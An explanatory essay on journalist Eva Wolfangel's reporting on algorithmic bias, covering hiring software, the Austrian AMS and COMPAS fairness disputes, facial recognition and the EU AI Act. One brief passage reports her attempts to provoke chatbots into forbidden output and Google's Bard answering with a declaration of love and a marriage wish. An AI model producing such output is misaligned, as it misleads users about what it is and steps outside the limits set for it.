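# Eva Wolfangel's reporting on algorithmic bias, discrimination and AI ethics

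## Who Eva Wolfangel is and how she reports on technology

Eva Wolfangel is a German freelance journalist who covers artificial intelligence, virtual reality, computer security and the ethics of technology for DIE ZEIT, ZEIT ONLINE, Technology Review and other German-language media. Her subjects include algorithmic bias, which occurs when a computer system systematically produces worse results for some groups of people than for others. News outlets have covered it since at least 2015. *Algorithmen, KI und soziale Diskriminierung*, an academic text on the subject, cites headlines from the BBC, the Guardian, ZEIT ONLINE and others, and puts the number of known cases in the hundreds.

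Wolfangel worked in local news before she covered technology. The career office at Humboldt University of Berlin advised her to find a more sensible job than journalism, but after graduating in 2002 she joined a small newspaper. For three years she had "no chance to write big articles" there, she told Knight Science Journalism, MIT's fellowship programme for science reporters. She has worked freelance since 2008, according to *Eva Wolfangel*, a profile on CASW Showcase, a site that features science writing. She struggled for the first few years, emailing editors one story idea after another and getting no answers.

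In 2018 the Association of British Science Writers named Wolfangel European Science Writer of the Year for a group of stories that included "Who Was That?". She spent 2019/20 at MIT as a Knight Science Journalism Fellow, studying cybersecurity and how journalists might meet their audience in virtual reality. In 2020 she won the German Reporter Prize for a reportage about living in virtual worlds. Silbersalz Festival's short biography, *Eva Wolfangel*, also lists the Georg von Holtzbrinck Award for Science Journalism. Her book *Ein falscher Klick* ("One Wrong Click"), on hackers, cyberwar and state espionage, came out in autumn 2022. She hosts the technology podcast *They Talk Tech* with Svea Eckert, a journalist at the public broadcaster ARD. Her work also covers virtual worlds and hackers, so she approaches discrimination as a generalist on how technology affects people.

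### Technology told through people

Wolfangel writes about technical subjects as stories with people in them. Many people told her this couldn't work because stories need characters and science deals in facts, but she found that readers shared her interest in the people behind the technology. She told Knight Science Journalism that this approach is more work but reaches a broader audience "because people like to read stories". She also tries out the machines herself, and in Japan she wore robotic arms that she steered with her feet.

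A portrait in the Protestant magazine chrismon is a clear example of Wolfangel's method. It deals with "white hat" hacking, which means breaking into the systems of universities or public offices to make them safer. The teaser on her chrismon author page, *Eva Wolfangel*, introduces the subject through one man, René Rehme, a white hat with a dark past.

AI makes this harder, because the change worth reporting is often a small shift spread over millions of people, with no obvious protagonist. "Do You Speak ChatGPTese?", a 2025 article she wrote with Lenz Jacobsen, covers one such shift. According to the teaser on Worldcrunch, a site that publishes international journalism in English, a study of hundreds of thousands of YouTube videos and podcasts found that AI is changing how people speak as well as how they write. That raises worries about cultural sameness and about who controls the words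 people use. Even a reader who knows nothing about language models can wonder whether AI has changed their own speech.

She does something similar in conversation. In autumn 2023 she was the guest in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a podcast episode from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). To explain the difference between intuitive and slower thinking, she asked the host, Jöran Muuß-Merholz, how many animals Moses took onto the ark. He offered "two" as the intuitive answer. She pointed out that it was Noah and said that the newest language models no longer fall for the trick.

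### How a hiring system picks up bias

In the same interview, Wolfangel gave her own working definition of AI and added that no definition is generally accepted. Programmers used to write explicit if-then rules, and some people called the result AI, but she uses the term only for machine learning. A machine learning system receives inputs with their matching outputs, finds patterns that connect them, and then computes outputs for new inputs. The past examples from which it derives its rules are called training data.

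Suna, Hoffmann and Mollen (2024) explain that data by and about people often contain prejudices and stereotypes, which AI systems pick up along with every other pattern and then reproduce. They also object to the humanlike "intelligence" that the term AI suggests, since the systems bear no responsibility for anything. Wolfangel made a similar point about chatbots, that people tend to assume anything that talks fluently is intelligent.

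Suppose a company wants software to sort job applications. It has 1,000 old files from about equally qualified applicants, 800 men and 200 women, and each file records whether a recruiter invited the person to an interview. The software uses these files to work out how to score every new applicant. This is automated decision-making, the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people. The term applies whether the score rejects someone outright or only moves them to the bottom of a recruiter's list. A low ranking can still harm an applicant, because the recruiter may never read that far down. TAB (2020), the German parliament's office for technology assessment, discusses how people handle suggestions from an algorithm in part of its background paper on such systems.

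Bias can enter here through unrepresentative data. Suppose a training certificate held mostly by women predicts good work but appears in only four of the 1,000 files. Four cases are too few to establish a reliable pattern, so the software gives the certificate little or no weight, even if every recruiter was fair. An overall accuracy figure may not reveal this problem. If the software misjudges 40 of 800 men (5%) and 50 of 200 women (25%), it is wrong about 90 of 1,000 people, and the company can truthfully advertise 91% accuracy.

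More files from women would help with that, but they would not remove past discrimination from the records. Suppose the recruiters invited 400 of the 800 men (50%) and only 60 of the 200 women (30%). Software trained on these files to predict whom a recruiter would invite will correctly predict that recruiters prefer men. Training it on another 10,000 decisions by the same recruiters would make it reproduce that preference more reliably. The fault is in the task the company chose, which the software performs correctly.

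Deleting the applicants' gender may not remove the bias, because the software can still pick it up through proxies. A proxy is a recorded feature that stands in for one that is left out, as a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin. Suppose 120 of the women and 40 of the men once worked part-time, and the recruiters ignored this, inviting half the men and 30% of the women whether or not they had worked part-time. They then invited 36 women and 20 men from the 160 part-timers, or 35%, and 404 of the other 840 applicants, or 48%. Even without the gender column, the files show that part-timers were invited less often, so the software marks them down. This penalises 60% of the women and 5% of the men, although the recruiters never held part-time work against those 40 men.

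The company could also delete the part-time column, but another feature may then have the same effect, and if the company keeps deleting features, the software will eventually have nothing left to sort by. Sorting is the software's purpose, so Beck distinguishes differentiation from discrimination in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Diskriminierung*. Numbers alone are not enough to decide where the line between them runs or which fairness criterion should mark it.

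Researchers disagree about where the fault lies. Suna and colleagues start from the data. *Algorithmen, KI und soziale Diskriminierung* goes further, arguing that so many errors of this kind point to sexism, racism and class discrimination in the architecture and workings of the technology. The example of the invented company gives some support to both views. The recruiters' prejudice was in the files before anyone wrote any code, but somebody also chose to predict invitations rather than, say, how well people later did the job, and that was a design choice. Blaming biased data is accurate, but it can understate the designers' responsibility.

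The example also shows a difficulty for a journalist who reports through individual people. Each of the 140 women without an invitation knows that she applied and was rejected, but 400 men were rejected too. Neither she nor a journalist who interviews her can tell from her case alone whether she would have been invited as a man. The gap between 30% and 50% appears only when someone compares all the files. A portrait can show how a rejection affects someone and make readers care about it. To show that the system is biased, the journalist needs someone with access to the numbers, usually a researcher, and the story then depends on how well the journalist explains the researcher's comparison.

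### What society is supposed to decide

Wolfangel told Knight Science Journalism in 2020 that she looks at how an innovation might change society and how it could go wrong. She wants the public to know about the debates around a technology so that society can decide what it wants from it, not to say "don't do it, watch out, this technology is dangerous". She held the same view in the bpb interview three years later, when she said society should think hard about which uses of AI it wants to see. Her example was care robots, and she asked whether we really want to save on humanity in health care, of all places.

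This is a demanding aim for someone who reports on discrimination. A reporter can warn readers by identifying a victim and a culprit, but to help them make a decision she also has to explain the choices. An article about the invented company would therefore have to do more than call its algorithm "racist" or "sexist". It would have to explain whether the bias came from thin data, which the company can fix by collecting more, or from old prejudice, which it can't fix that way. It would also have to explain that the recruiters were already discriminating before the software, so scrapping it would hand the decision back to them.

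Wolfangel wants the public to decide, but she also gives her own opinion. In the interview, she called it problematic to let a digital assistant whisper topics into one's ear during a private conversation, because curiosity about each other is part of what makes people human.

Her stated aim leaves much open, including who takes part. She told Knight Science Journalism that the future will be good if the whole of society talks these things through, or failing that as many people as possible, so she accepts that some will be missing. This matters more with discrimination than elsewhere, because the people who get the worse results are often a minority, like the 200 women among 1,000 applicants. A majority that benefits from a system could discuss it at length and still keep it. Most people would say that an applicant's right to equal treatment does not depend on the outcome of that discussion.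 Public deliberation can settle whether a town wants care robots, but it seems much less suited to settling whether some residents may get worse treatment than others. Wolfangel does not separate these cases in the two interviews.

Her project at MIT was partly an attempt to involve more people in journalism. She imagined virtual meeting rooms where readers could watch journalists work and accompany them to an interview, and she hoped this would reduce distrust of the media. It might, but only among readers who are willing to use virtual reality.

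*Diversity in Media Coverage and the Social Consequences of Artificial Intelligence* analysed about 600 pieces that nine wide-reaching news outlets published between December 2022 and November 2023. Coverage of AI and inequality focused heavily on gender and race, sometimes on the two together, and gave other kinds of inequality little or no attention. If that holds more widely, the public discussion Wolfangel hopes for starts from the kinds of inequality journalists have chosen to cover, and it may leave out people whom software disadvantages because of age or poverty.

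Laws take years, but researchers at Stanford told Wolfangel that one could plan at most half a year ahead because AI kept developing in ways nobody expected, she said in the bpb interview. She also thought many young people used chatbots remarkably uncritically and were unprepared for made-up answers, so she wants schools to spend more time on critical thinking and on discussion between humans. That is sensible, but it means the public that is supposed to decide still has to learn some of what the decision requires.

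### Her articles on AI, by date

Her first pieces on the subject date from around 2012 and 2013, before she used the term "artificial intelligence". One was about simulating how crowds of pedestrians move, and another was about what makes a voice likeable. Some years later she wrote about software meant to recognise depression, or reliability, from how a person speaks.

Of all these, the voice analysis is most closely related to algorithmic bias. Wolfangel told bpb that AI is very good at recognising many factors in a voice, including psychological ones. That claim deserves some caution when the factor is reliability. A microphone can record pitch and tempo, but somebody has to decide which speakers in the training data count as reliable, and the software then learns that person's judgement. An accent could become a proxy for origin, as part-time work did for gender.

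Wolfangel's Worldcrunch author page, *Eva Wolfangel*, lists two more recent articles on the regulation of technology and its cultural effects. "Digital Sovereignty v. Deregulation? Europe's Tech Debate Misses The Point" appeared on 29 May 2025. Its teaser contrasts the complaint that strict regulation stifles innovation with the view that smart rules may be Europe's greatest strength. "Do You Speak ChatGPTese?", written with Jacobsen, followed in August. Neither article mentions discrimination in its headline or teaser.

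## Algorithms that judge people, and the research on fairness

Wolfangel told the bpb podcast in 2023 that she had written a lot about machines that pick up racist and other prejudices from their data. A researcher had told her about one system with a racist bias. The developers tried to remove all information about ethnic origin, but the software inferred it from proxies such as names and addresses.

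She concluded that nobody can simply filter out the bias and still have a system that works. She would rather start with regulation and rule out uses where society can't control the problem.

She named neither the researcher nor the system, so her example doesn't show how large the bias was or what else the developers tried. Other researchers have examined two systems in far more detail, an Austrian one that rates jobseekers and an American one that rates offenders. She didn't mention either in the interview, but they are a good test of her conclusion. They support what she said about deleting data, though developers have other options.

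### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

*Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?* (Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann, 2018), a legal analysis, describes the software that Austria's public employment service, AMS, chose to help it spend its money where it would do the most good. The program sorts unemployed people into three groups, with good, middling or poor prospects of finding work, and AMS planned to concentrate its support on the middling group from 2020. All women receive a deduction because of their sex. Women with children who need care receive a further deduction, but men in the same position do not, because according to the developers such duties had no negative effect on men's chances.

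Gender is an explicit part of the formula here, so the software needs no proxy for it. In their background paper for the German parliament, *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen*, Kolleck and Orwat (2020) suspect that the public would never have heard of the deductions if AMS hadn't published its method. They also ask whether this is discrimination at all, given that the middle group gets the most help.

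Whether the deduction for being a woman helps or harms her depends on which group it moves her out of. If a man just makes it into the top group, a woman with the same record falls into the middle group and gets more support than he does. If a man just makes it into the middle group, he gets support, while a woman with the same record falls into the bottom group and loses it. The deduction thus harms the woman who already had the poorer chances. The formula alone doesn't show how many women are in each position or what caseworkers do with the result.

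The head of AMS defended the deduction as a description of the labour market, arguing that women face disadvantages there and that an agency can't support them properly if it ignores this. Critics replied that software which reproduces discrimination also discriminates. They added that it may make matters worse, because a woman who gets no support after a poor forecast has less chance of finding work, which makes the forecast come true. The two positions are closer than they sound, because AMS needed to know that women have a harder time but didn't have to spend less on people with poor forecasts. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann accordingly blame the people who use an algorithm, not the algorithm itself.

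Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann also see harm before anyone decides on support. A caseworker who reads on her screen that women have poor prospects will expect this of every woman she meets. The jobseeker then has to show that she is different, without knowing which data the software used or how it weighed them. In its 1983 census ruling, Germany's Constitutional Court worried about computers that combine many details about one person. The AMS software attributes to one person what it has calculated from other people's records, and the two think this can restrict her freedom to present herself just as much.

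Taken strictly, the argument would count against almost any statistical forecast about a person, including a doctor's, but they don't take it that far. They would consider banning such analyses in areas especially prone to discrimination, just as EU law already bans gender-based insurance rates, and would extend the bans to proxies such as part-time work where necessary. This is close to Wolfangel's own remedy of judging each use separately.

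Existing law gave the jobseekers little protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, but at AMS a caseworker made the final decision. The European Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It ruled that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if, say, a bank relies heavily on it. Austria's data protection authority had already prohibited the AMS system in August 2020, and AMS fought the order in court.

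### COMPAS and its two error rates

American courts deciding on bail or probation use COMPAS, software that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. It doesn't take race as an input. Its fairness has been vigorously debated for years, though Räz (2022), in *COMPAS*, found that the German-speaking world had taken little notice.

*The hidden bias in AI*, an article from the German research foundation VolkswagenStiftung, retells the best-known comparison. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18 at the time, got a score of 8 out of 10 after stealing a bicycle, while a man with convictions for other thefts and more serious crimes got a 3. The philosopher Dietmar Hübner, who leads a research project on bias in algorithms, called the results disconcerting.

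The pair is memorable but proves little. The man was 41, and young people reoffend more often than middle-aged ones, so a score calculated without regard to race could still have been much higher for Borden. Even an excellent forecasting method will be badly wrong about some individuals.

The American news organisation ProPublica made the pair famous in 2016. More importantly, it compared COMPAS scores with the later records of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 24% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The opposite mistake favoured white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants who did.

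Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Roughly six in ten people with a medium or high score reoffended, whether they were Black or white, so a judge could interpret such a score the same way for everyone.

These two measures are easy to confuse, and Kolleck and Orwat's background paper does so. It gives ProPublica's figures of 45% and 24% as the share of people in the high-risk group who stayed law-abiding, but ProPublica had calculated the share of law-abiding people who had a raised score. If the paper's version were correct, a high score would be wrong almost twice as often for Black people as for white people, and Northpointe would have had no defence.

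### Why the fairness criteria conflict

A fairness criterion is a precise condition, usually statistical, that a system must meet to count as treating groups equally. ProPublica wanted equal false positive rates, while Northpointe wanted a flag to be equally reliable in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait (here, people who would not reoffend) whom a system wrongly flags.

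Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A 500 people reoffend, and in group B 300 do. The software flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

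The software is fair by Northpointe's criterion but plainly unfair by ProPublica's, because it is more than twice as likely to flag someone who would never reoffend if that person is in group A rather than group B. This happens without any tampering, because group A has more reoffenders and the software therefore flags more of its members. When flags are equally reliable in both groups, more flags mean more mistakes, and in group A these mistakes fall on a smaller number of people who would not reoffend.

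The same thing can be written as a formula. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, c the share of reoffenders the software catches and v the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Then:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × c × (1 − v) / v

For group A that gives 1 × 0.6 × 0.67, or 40%, and for group B 0.43 × 0.6 × 0.67, or 17%. If c and v are the same for both groups, the false positive rates can match only if the groups reoffend equally often or the software never flags anyone wrongly. HIIG (2019), a Berlin research institute for internet and society, came to the same conclusion using the example of bank loans to women and men. A bank could in theory satisfy all three criteria in the example, but this practically never happens. In the example, the bank would turn down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

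A court could still choose ProPublica's criterion, but this would create other problems. Suppose it raises the score threshold for group A until the software flags only 250 people there, of whom 165 reoffend. The software then wrongly flags 85 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, which is 17%, as in group B. But it catches only 33% of the reoffenders in group A instead of 60%, missing 135 more than before. Two defendants with identical scores may also be treated differently because they belong to different groups, which many people would call outright discrimination.

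Nobody can calculate which of these is worst. A harmless defendant in group A has good reason to care about the false positive rate, and a judge has good reason to want a score that means the same for everyone. The consequences of a flag also matter. A wrong flag that takes away someone's freedom is much worse than one that sends them on an unnecessary training course, so the best criterion for a court may be a poor one for a job centre.

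The reoffending figures are open to doubt because court records contain arrests and charges, not crimes. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will appear to reoffend more often even if they behave like everyone else. Part of the gap between 500 and 300 could therefore come from differences in policing.

Wolfangel is right that deleting ethnic origin doesn't remove the bias, but her conclusion goes too far here. A court can change who bears the errors by raising the threshold for group A, without deleting anything. To do so, or even to notice the gap between groups, it has to know who belongs to which group, so deleting that information can get in the way. HIIG was more optimistic than Wolfangel about the technical side and considered it feasible to make algorithms learn not to discriminate, provided that lawmakers want this and that researchers first work out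 what fairness means in each situation.

### Human judgement and software

The alternative to software is people, who have prejudices too. At the beginning of 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that lay people predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which made the software look pointless. A later study in *Science Advances* only partly replicated this, according to Science Media Center's *Genauigkeit von Algorithmen bei Vorhersage für Risiko von Rückfallkriminalität*. Random participants on Amazon's platform for small online jobs matched COMPAS when given just five facts. Under more realistic conditions, with more facts and no feedback on whether their predictions were right, the algorithms did better.

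That is a serious argument for the software, but it doesn't address ProPublica's criticism. A forecast can be more accurate than a judge overall even if most of its mistakes harm one group.

Software is also easier to test than people. An auditor can run 1,000 applications through a hiring program, change "man" to "woman" in every file and run them again, whereas a recruiter would notice the repetition. The test misses proxies for gender, such as career breaks and part-time jobs, because they stay the same in the changed files. The auditor therefore also has to compare the results for real men and real women. This is easier with a program that scores everyone the same way than with twenty recruiters who each have their own habits.

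VolkswagenStiftung counters that people know they make mistakes and have taken precautions. They consult each other, form diverse committees, appoint equal opportunity officers and pass anti-discrimination laws. It says none of this yet applies to algorithms. That is an overstatement about the laws, because Kolleck and Orwat note that Germany's General Equal Treatment Act applies whatever technology someone uses and, under certain conditions, makes discrimination easier to prove. The objection is stronger for the other precautions, since a program has no colleagues to challenge its decisions.

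When people worry that an algorithm will make wrong decisions, the usual answer is that a human will check the result and sign it off. Wolfangel explained her doubts about this to bpb with an example from medicine. A researcher who developed an AI system for emergency departments told her that, in simulations, many lives would be saved if the system always made the decision. But a human can check the system's suggestion only with some understanding of why the system made it, Wolfangel said, and research had not yet found a way to get the kind of explanation a person would give. Existing methods only reconstructed afterwards which factors might have mattered.

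Kolleck and Orwat describe a hospital case in which a system rated patients with chronic or multiple illnesses as less likely to die than patients who had only pneumonia. In the training data, the sicker patients had died less often because doctors had treated them intensively, but the system had no usable record of that treatment. It therefore classified the most vulnerable patients as needing the least care. A doctor who sees only the risk score may trust it, but a doctor who can also see that a chronic illness lowers the score will know at once that something is wrong.

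In 2020 there was little research on how people deal with algorithms' suggestions, and the findings were mixed. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake tend to trust it less than a human, even a human who makes more mistakes. Some professionals adjust what they enter until the result fits their own opinion. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann feared that caseworkers at AMS would do the opposite and simply adopt whatever the computer recommended. If some people work around the algorithm and others defer to it, the human check adds another source of unequal treatment.

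Audits help only if somebody can carry them out. Amazon's software for ranking job applicants dates from 2014, but outsiders didn't learn until 2018 that it disadvantaged women. Kolleck and Orwat also describe how the rental platform Airbnb used software to search for online traces of traits such as "neuroticism" or "badness" and excluded people on that basis, above all sex workers. Airbnb didn't tell them that it had used software or what the software had found. Where outsiders do get access, they often test too little. *Algorithmen, KI und soziale Diskriminierung* criticises tests that check only whether a system works in a narrow technical sense, not how it affects society, and such a test could have found no fault with the AMS formula.

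Kolleck and Orwat discuss a duty to tell people when such a system is in use, and a right for associations to sue on behalf of those affected. An association could gather the hundreds of cases needed to show a pattern. Six years later, German lawmakers were revising the General Equal Treatment Act. In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) criticise the draft for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. They point out that women often get worse ratings than men when they apply for jobs, and that human recruiters no longer do all of the rating.

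### Stereotypes in generated text and images

Chatbots and image generators describe people, though they don't usually reject them. Wolfangel told bpb in 2023 that she often tried to get language models to produce text they weren't supposed to. Google's Bard responded with a declaration of love and a wish to marry her. OpenAI's chatbot was much harder to provoke, but she found its answers more boring and less creative. She thought AI researchers could not avoid this trade-off.

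Wolfangel's tests were good at finding answers that break a rule, but stereotyped answers mostly don't break one. *Algorithmische Darstellungsverzerrungen in Medien* (2026), from bidt, a German research institute for digital transformation, gives the example of a generated picture of a group of young doctors. A viewer may check it for deformed hands and find nothing wrong. The problem becomes visible only when the same kinds of people appear in many pictures. Three years after Wolfangel's experiments, bidt finds that AI still regularly produces stereotyped text and images of women, older people and minorities, while many people associate AI with objectivity and fairness.

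Researchers can measure this by counting, as they did with search engines before generative AI. *Algorithmen, KI und soziale Diskriminierung* cites a 2015 comparison by Kay and colleagues, in which women made up about 27% of chief executives in the United States but only 11% of those in image search results. An image generator that showed 11% would be wrong by any standard, but it is harder to say whether it should show 27% or 50%. The 27% figure describes the labour market as it was, and the head of AMS defended his formula on the same grounds.

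## Facial recognition and the dispute over the EU AI Act

Wolfangel told bpb that the remedy for biased machines starts with regulation and includes ruling out uses that society can't control. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, partly does this. It sets duties according to how risky a use is and bans a few uses altogether, several of which involve people's faces.

Wolfangel wrote about AI bias before facial recognition became the standard example. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung published her article "Künstliche Intelligenz voller Vorurteile" ("Artificial Intelligence Full of Prejudice") on 5 September 2017, according to *Press for my research*, a University of Utah list of press coverage. The list also includes a New York Times headline from February 2018, "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy".

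In May 2025 Wolfangel defended Europe's technology rules against business leaders who wanted to loosen or scrap them. Her article doesn't mention facial recognition, but the technology is a good test of her argument because the AI Act regulates it most strictly and the police have a serious case for using it.

### Confirming an identity and searching a crowd

When someone unlocks a phone with their face, the software compares that face with one stored record to confirm that they are who they claim to be. Passport gates do the same. Police searches use biometric identification, which compares one face with a whole database to find out whose it is. *Gesichtserkennung* (Bauer, Gogoll and Zuber, 2021), a study for the research institute bidt, distinguishes both uses from classification, in which software guesses someone's age, gender or mood without identifying them.

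AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) points out that unlocking a phone is also voluntary and happens on the device itself. A passer-by in a railway station has not consented and may not notice the camera.

Searching a database also produces far more errors. Apple puts the chance that a stranger's face will unlock an iPhone at one in a million. Suppose the police had software that good and a list of 1,000 wanted people. The software would compare every passer-by with all 1,000, and each comparison could go wrong:

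chance of a false alarm per passer-by = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%

At an error rate of 0.1%, 100,000 passers-by produce about 100 false alarms. A phone owner would probably never notice this error rate, but it could keep the station police busy all day. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent and assumes that a station camera captures a face as clearly as a phone held at arm's length. In practice, blurred pictures and faces turned to the side make recognition much harder.

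Now suppose that ten of the 100,000 are wanted and the software recognises nine of them. The officers get about 109 alarms, of which nine are correct. Roughly 92% of the people they stop are not wanted, even though the software judged 99.9% of the crowd correctly.

Germany's federal police ran the country's first large live test of facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station, starting in 2017. Three cameras filmed two exits and an escalator, and three programs tried to pick out about 300 volunteers. Bauer and colleagues report that the best program found 82.8% of them on average in the second phase. All three together found more than 90%, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. The police and the interior ministry called the test a success. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, accused the police of combining the programs to make the results look better.

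The results depend on how the police combined the three programs. If an alarm from any one program counts, the police find more of the people they are looking for but also get the false alarms of all three. Requiring all three to agree reduces both false alarms and hits. The two headline figures describe the same system only if the same rule produced both.

Even 109 alarms with nine hits could be useful to the police. No officer can compare 100,000 faces with 1,000 photographs, but a few officers can check 109 people, and many of the mistakes will be obvious at a glance. If one of the ten wanted people is planning an attack, most travellers would probably accept a hundred short identity checks, but they would be less willing to accept them every day to catch shoplifters.

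### Who gets the false alarms

A total of 100 false alarms can hide a gap between groups, as the hiring software's overall accuracy did. Suppose a tenth of the crowd belongs to a group with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, while the rate for everyone else is 0.05%. The system would wrongly flag 50 of the 10,000 people in the group and 45 of the other 90,000, so the overall rate would still be about 0.1%.

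The best-known evidence of such gaps is the 2018 study *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They found that two widely used sets of test photographs consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so a program could score well on them and still fail with dark-skinned people. They used a more balanced set of their own to test commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The programs misidentified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini (2019) testified about the findings to the US House of Representatives.

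*Gender Shades* tested programs that guess a person's gender. It is often cited against police searches, which match faces instead, but its 34.7% error rate doesn't measure how often a police search will mistake one woman for another. The study did show that the industry's own tests could miss a large failure because they included too few of the people it affected.

Companies can also close such gaps. In a 2020 follow-up, software from Microsoft and Amazon showed almost no difference between skin types when guessing gender, though differences in estimating age remained. The researchers took this as a sign that public criticism had worked.

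Some police software still has the problem. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the face search used with the country's police database. At a low threshold for declaring a match, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9%. These figures come from one program at one setting. A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives but miss more of the people the police are looking for. But the figures are for police face search, the use at issue here, and are much more recent than those in *Gender Shades*.

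Bauer and colleagues note that software with higher error rates for women or for people with darker skin may violate the equality clause of Germany's constitution. A developer could in principle address this objection with better training data and more careful testing.

### Surveillance that works

The objection to surveillance itself applies however accurate the technology is. Bauer and colleagues write that even perfectly reliable facial recognition would not automatically be lawful. The Constitutional Court's 1983 census ruling gave people a right to informational self-determination, which in principle lets them decide when and how far to reveal details of their lives. A live search at a station intrudes on this right for everyone who walks past, including the 99,891 people who trigger no alarm.

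Facial recognition can do harm even when it makes no errors and leads to no arrests. Someone who expects the police to identify every face at a demonstration may decide to stay at home. More accurate software makes this harm worse, because a program that misses nobody could record every trip a person makes through the city, while one that misses a fifth of the people it is looking for will often lose track of someone.

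Bauer and colleagues do not fundamentally object to the police comparing a suspect caught on video with their own database. They are much more critical of searching footage of a mass event afterwards, as the Hamburg police did after the G20 summit, because most of the people in it did nothing wrong. They doubt that the general clauses in existing law are enough and want parliament to either pass a specific law or make the police stop.

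The three would permit live searches in public places only in response to a concrete danger to life, liberty or the state, or to an especially serious crime. A judge would have to order the search, and the police could run it only for a limited time, at places such as stations and airports where they expect to find the person. They also want a moratorium until the public has debated the matter, and would allow such searches only if society accepts them.

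This comes close to Wolfangel's wish for society to decide, but it also protects minorities from the majority. The constitution sets the limit, and the public can refuse even what the constitution allows. But they don't explain how anyone would know that the debate was over.

### What the AI Act bans and what it regulates

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in spring 2021. Parliament asked for extensive changes in summer 2023 and reached a compromise with the member states that December, as Humanistische Union's *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen?* recounts. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025.

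The AI Act forbids the police to use live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must approve each search in advance, although in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The exceptions apply in a country only once it passes a law allowing them, and that law may be stricter than the Act.

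Searching recorded footage is legal under the Act but counts as high-risk, the category for systems in listed sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. Software that only confirms a claimed identity is not high-risk, so the law, too, treats a passport gate differently from a crowd search. The distinction between live and recorded footage is harder to defend, because a search the next morning can reveal who attended a demonstration just as well as a live one.

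Under the AI Act, the makers of high-risk systems must assess the risks, keep records and test for accuracy. They must use suitably representative data and check it for bias that could lead to discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct that bias. The Act doesn't specify which of the competing fairness criteria to use, so a company can comply and still face the same dispute.

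People must also be able to oversee a high-risk system. With biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That would filter out many of the 100 false alarms at the station, but it would take a lot of staff time. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police and the asylum authorities from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate, and mistakes by these authorities can deprive people of their freedom.

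The voice software Wolfangel wrote about years earlier illustrates the categories. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A program that rates how reliable an applicant sounds would more likely count as a high-risk hiring system, which a company could sell if it met the requirements.

### Wolfangel in Heilbronn

In an article from May 2025, Wolfangel described the German dispute over these rules at a three-day technology conference in Heilbronn, hosted by the newspaper Handelsblatt and the Schwarz Foundation. The official subject was digital sovereignty, meaning how European companies can depend less on American technology firms, but she found that the speakers mostly complained about regulation. Worldcrunch translated and adapted her article, so some of the English wording may not be hers.

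Claudia Nemat of Deutsche Telekom called AI regulation "German fear codified into law". The MIT researcher Andrew McAfee thought Europe's strict rules made innovation impossible. Bayer's chief executive, Bill Anderson, wanted to scrap the AI Act and have Europe's ten leading AI figures rewrite it. Wolfangel remarked that such a conference was the only place where anyone could suggest, without being ridiculed, that the regulated should write their own rules. State secretary Thomas Jarzombek blamed worker protection for making failure too expensive, and digital minister Karsten Wildberger called for more confidence and willingness to take risks.

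Her reply builds on a definition from one of the executives, Rolf Schumann of the retail company Schwarz Group, who said sovereignty means being able to walk away from the negotiating table. Schwarz uses Google's cloud, but it negotiated until only Schwarz could access its sensitive data, and it also built an alternative. Wolfangel concludes that bargaining power comes from making demands. She argues that Europe loses some of the sovereignty it says it wants if it gives in when American companies threaten to withhold a service because of European rules.

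This is her best argument, because it uses the conference's own goal to argue against its main demand. But Schumann could make demands because he was able to go elsewhere. A small company without a second supplier can't do that, and passing a law would not provide it with a data centre. Wolfangel asks how Europe could develop competitive alternatives and notes that few people in Heilbronn wanted to discuss it.

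She also argues that strict rules can't be what holds Europe back. She writes that China's rules on data and AI are stricter and that California copied its privacy law from the EU, yet both produce technological breakthroughs. Speakers in Heilbronn kept citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose language model had rivalled American ones at a fraction of the cost, without mentioning the rules it worked under.

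That disproves McAfee's claim that strict rules make innovation impossible, though DeepSeek might have done even better without them. The comparison is also loose. Chinese rules coexist with extensive state surveillance, and Wolfangel herself says that the Chinese and American governments increasingly intrude on citizens' private lives. California's law mostly lets people opt out of the sale of their data, while European law requires a company to have a legal basis before it processes any.

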